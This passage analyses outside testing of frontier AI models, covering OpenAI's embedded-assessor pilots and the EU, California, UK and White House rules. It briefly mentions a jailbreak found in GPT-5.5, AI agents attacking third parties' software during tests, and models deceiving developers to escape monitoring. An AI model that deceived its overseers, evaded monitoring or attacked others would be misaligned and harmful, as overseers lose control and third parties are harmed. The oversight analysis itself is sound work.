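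Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he concluded that the programme falls short of the pledge, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz found this plausible, but thought OpenAI's failure to mention Altman's stronger promise suggested that the company was retreating from it.

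OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Ahmad wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. Starting small is a reasonable way to test security arrangements, and the planned follow-up with Transluce is consistent with that, but it doesn't explain why the pledge was so much broader. The lack of standards is also a weaker excuse than it was, because Charnock and colleagues had published detailed recommendations in September, and the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, had set out minimum conditions.

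The pilots meet some of those recommendations. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and to be able to take unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's committee, and Transluce can do both. They also want continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, but Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months. Short visits make it hard to check fixes. If Transluce reports a weak test in January and OpenAI replaces it in March, the people who understood the weakness will have left and can't check the replacement unless they return for the 2027 assessment.

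Narrow access weakens reassuring conclusions more than alarming ones. If METR finds serious misbehaviour in the training run, that is enough to show that OpenAI has a problem, even without access to Slack or the other runs. To conclude that OpenAI's models don't subvert their developers, an assessor would need to know that nothing important lay outside the agreed scope, which is very difficult under the current terms. The pilots could therefore be useful for finding faults, even if their clean results deserve little confidence.

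Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. The published terms ensure that the committee receives Transluce's full findings, but don't require OpenAI to respond to them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer name a senior employee to be responsible for the response, publish which recommendations it will adopt, and report regularly on its progress. OpenAI could take these steps without giving the assessors access to any more files.

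## Rules on outside testing in the EU, California, the UK and Washington

No law required OpenAI to admit its embedded assessors, and the company decided how much they could see. Public rules can take some of these decisions away from developers. By December 2026, the European Union had a code of practice backed by legislation, California had a disclosure law, Britain had a testing institute without legal powers, and the White House had a voluntary agreement with six companies. Of the four, only the EU's code makes outside testing of powerful models the default, with two exceptions.

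### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models and to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't require outsiders to do this work.

That requirement comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Others, including Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, have to show compliance some other way.

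Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each systemic risk, they evaluate the model themselves and also have independent outsiders evaluate it. The methods can include red teaming, and testers' efforts to bring out dangerous abilities should match what realistic attackers could do.

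The Code allows two exceptions to outside evaluation. The first covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been assessed. The second applies if the company looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't appoint any. The company may then go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code gives no formula for this. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations have the skills and security to do these evaluations.

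Under the Code, evaluators should get adequate access, information, computing power and time. Depending on the risk, that can mean access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, signals from inside it, and earlier test results. The Code's benchmark for most evaluations is at least 20 business days. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that some current practice falls well short of the benchmark, though it doesn't prove a breach, since OpenAI may have met the Code through other evaluators.

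The Code also covers researchers who test a model after its release. Signatories give an adequate number of them free access and promise not to retaliate against those who follow basic rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. A company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would make the danger materially worse. OpenAI's private biology bounty, by contrast, puts findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

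The company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising such models. The report includes any available reports by the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why the company chose those evaluators. If nobody outside the company tested the model, the company has to justify that. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive details from it.

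Reports of serious incidents have separate deadlines, ranging from two days for grave disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. A report of a serious cybersecurity breach must reach the AI Office within five days.

Under the Act, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. That power is for investigating a possible breach or a systemic risk, so it doesn't establish routine testing before every release.

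### What California makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

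A developer can meet SB 53's duty to disclose the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement by writing "No third-party evaluators took part", provided its framework hasn't promised otherwise. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to give the evaluators' names, hours or access, or to publish their report. The law doesn't require outside testing either, but it makes exaggerating such testing riskier because a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation.

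Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The attacks AI agents made on third parties' software during tests in summer 2026 would probably not qualify, because nobody was physically hurt.

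California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, or 3%.

### Testing by agreement in Britain

AISI relies on developers' permission to test their models, and the weakness of this arrangement showed early. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports a parliamentary committee's finding that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite an agreement at the AI summit in November 2023.

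This was evident again in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. That is about 60% of the four weeks that the EU's Code treats as a reasonable minimum for most evaluations, so even a short interruption can use up much of the time available before a launch.

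Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the UK's AI minister on 4 September to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the letter, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah also asked what rules existed for reporting such incidents.

Another committee gave its own answer on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs praised AISI's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation, they wrote, does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. They identified ten gaps in Britain's framework and made recommendations for closing each one. The gaps include:

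- the lack of a statutory power to obtain models;
- the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- the absence of required safety evidence before release;
- the lack of a power to restrict or stop a model's deployment.

A legal right to receive a model does not ensure that testers can verify its safeguards. AISI had access to GPT-5.5 and found a jailbreak, but a configuration issue prevented it from checking how well OpenAI's final safeguards worked. To ensure it could make that check, AISI would also have needed a right to test the version that customers were using, and perhaps to delay the release until it had finished.

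The committee thought Britain might need to combine five approaches, including targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. It also wanted the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, a decision now largely left to developers.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). His office plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a compact that would include independent checks. An international agreement could cover developers that British law can't, but it will take time, and until then AISI has no firmer right of access to models than it had in 2023.

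### The White House Accord and its deadlines

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the Biden administration that they would have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, 2023). O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the pledges didn't settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) examined how well companies had kept these promises, and one of its three recommendations addressed commitments that were too vague.

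The Accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is voluntary and covers how they supervise themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

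The Accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical safeguards |
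| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to them |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The other deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before the company has any standards to audit against. The auditor might spend January helping to write them. That could produce better standards, but the auditor would later be judging its own advice.

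### Why an audit is different from red teaming

An auditor checks whether an organisation follows a standard or its own rules, while a red team tries to defeat the protections whether or not the rules were followed. The two can therefore correctly reach opposite results about the same system.

Suppose a company requires its staff to review every alarm from its weapons filter within an hour. An auditor picks 60 alarms at random and finds that staff reviewed all of them in time. If 5% of all reviews were late, a sample of 60 would have less than a 5% chance of including none of them, so this is fair evidence that staff follow the rule. A red team then finds a way of wording requests that sets off no alarm, so an attacker can still get weapons instructions even though the audit was accurate.

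An audit can also find a problem that red teaming misses. A red team might spend two weeks failing to get past the filter on the test system, while an auditor reading the company's records discovers that engineers had switched the filter off for one group of business customers. The red team would find this only if it happened to test one of those accounts.

Outside testers seldom know whether the safeguards they attacked are the ones customers get, and the Accord therefore deals with a weakness in outside testing. But a company could meet every date in the timetable without letting any outsider attack its models. Readers could also easily mistake an auditor's clean report for a finding that the model is safe.

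Some auditors have called for stricter terms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the Accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, argues that rules would protect careful firms from competitors who undercut them. Both auditors sell audits and would gain from rules that favoured established firms. The worry about undercutting is still reasonable, because a company could say it had hired an auditor whether the firm it chose interviewed 40 engineers or only read a policy document for a tenth of the price.

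Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest what may be part of a solution in the UK. AISI would help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that meet them.

### How the four compare

| Question | EU Code | California's SB 53 | AISI in Britain | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tester? | The developer, from evaluators who meet set criteria | The developer, if it uses one | AISI uses its own experts, but the developer decides whether to admit them | The company hires its auditor |
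| Who sets the threat model? | The developer, who must cover four named risks | The law defines catastrophic risk; the developer sets its own thresholds | AISI and the developer, by agreement | The company sets the standards for its controls; an audit needs no attacker |
| Who sees the report? | The AI Office, subject to confidentiality; the public gets a summary at most | The public gets the developer's summary | The developer and AISI, which decide what to publish | A board committee should review compliance; the timetable has no duty to publish |
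| Must the developer fix a finding? | Not each one, but it may not go ahead while it judges the risk unacceptable | Only if its own framework requires it | No | No legal duty |

Of the four systems, the EU's Code comes closest to requiring companies to fix the problems that testers find. A signatory that judges a risk unacceptable must reduce it, or restrict or withhold the model. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a serious finding by an outsider doesn't necessarily stop a release. The British committee listed the lack of defined harms and risk limits as the first gap, and none of the four systems has filled it.

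The rules also leave retesting largely to the developer. Under the Code, an outside evaluator can report a jailbreak to the company, and that report can reach the AI Office, but the evaluator has no general right to attack the safeguards again after the company repairs them.

### The industry's case for flexibility

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* describes practices that the Forum's member companies use or have considered, and proposes no binding standard. The Forum says outside assessments can complement a developer's own safety work "where appropriate" but can't replace it. The paper does not cover auditing or regulatory compliance, and identifies three functions for outside assessors.

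Outsiders can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or by reviewing its methods and reasoning, as METR did for gpt-oss. They can also use their own methods to test how robust a safety claim is, and the Forum includes adversarial testing in this category. Or they can supply skills the developer lacks, such as a biologist's judgement about which laboratory steps are hard. The Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold.

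The Forum is cautious mainly for practical reasons. There are few qualified assessors, and their different methods make their results hard to compare. Repeating a full set of tests is expensive. Deep access can also expose trade secrets or the model's weights, so the Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. These concerns are valid. For example, a rule that required ten weeks of testing for every minor update would waste the time of the few qualified assessors.

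But the paper also lists weaknesses of the lighter methods. Reviewers who only read about a test can't catch mistakes in how the developer ran it, and a company's documents describe the system it intended to build, which may differ from the one it runs. Both points favour hands-on access. The Forum says a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" to some assessors, while the EU's Code lists the version with the fewest safeguards among the access evaluators may need. Who decides what is necessary matters more than the difference between these positions. If the developer decides, an assessor who asks for a record the developer would rather not share can't appeal to anyone else.

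### Whether access should be mandatory

The strongest argument for a legal right of access is that without one, developers can choose when to be tested. A company that expects a bad result or is racing to release has more reason to refuse AISI than one with a strong model and good safeguards, so the public learns least about the models that most need testing. A legal right would also free assessors from having to please a developer to be invited back.

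The Forum complains that assessors are scarce and warns that the field can't grow to the necessary size without a clear way to pay for it. A legal requirement would create steady demand for assessors, which occasional invitations do not. But if that demand came before any rules on quality, much of the money might go to the cheapest firms.

Opponents of regulation worry that it will slow growth. In a June debate in the House of Lords, a peer said that the United States fears falling behind China, while Britain fears impeding growth and points to damage that regulation has done in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer denied that regulation and growth are incompatible. Giving one government institute access for a few weeks is a small burden compared with the cost of training a leading model, so this objection applies much more to broad licensing than to a right to test.

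Jurisdiction is a harder problem for Britain. The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might respond by releasing it there later. In September, American companies under such a law would have faced both a British order to hand over their models and a White House request to hold them back.

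Requiring companies to allow outside tests might also damage the cooperation that makes the tests useful. In AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies' engineers shared much more than the finished model. It is much harder for a court to make engineers volunteer what they suspect is wrong with a model than to make a company provide the model.

A legal right therefore works better as a minimum that developers can exceed than as a replacement for agreements. It could give testers access to the model and safeguards that customers will use, enough time to attack them, a retest after any serious finding, and permission to publish whether the fix worked. The EU already has the investigative part of such a power, and Britain could begin with the models on sale there, over which its legal authority is clearest. Testing before release would remain the hardest part to secure without Washington's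 agreement.
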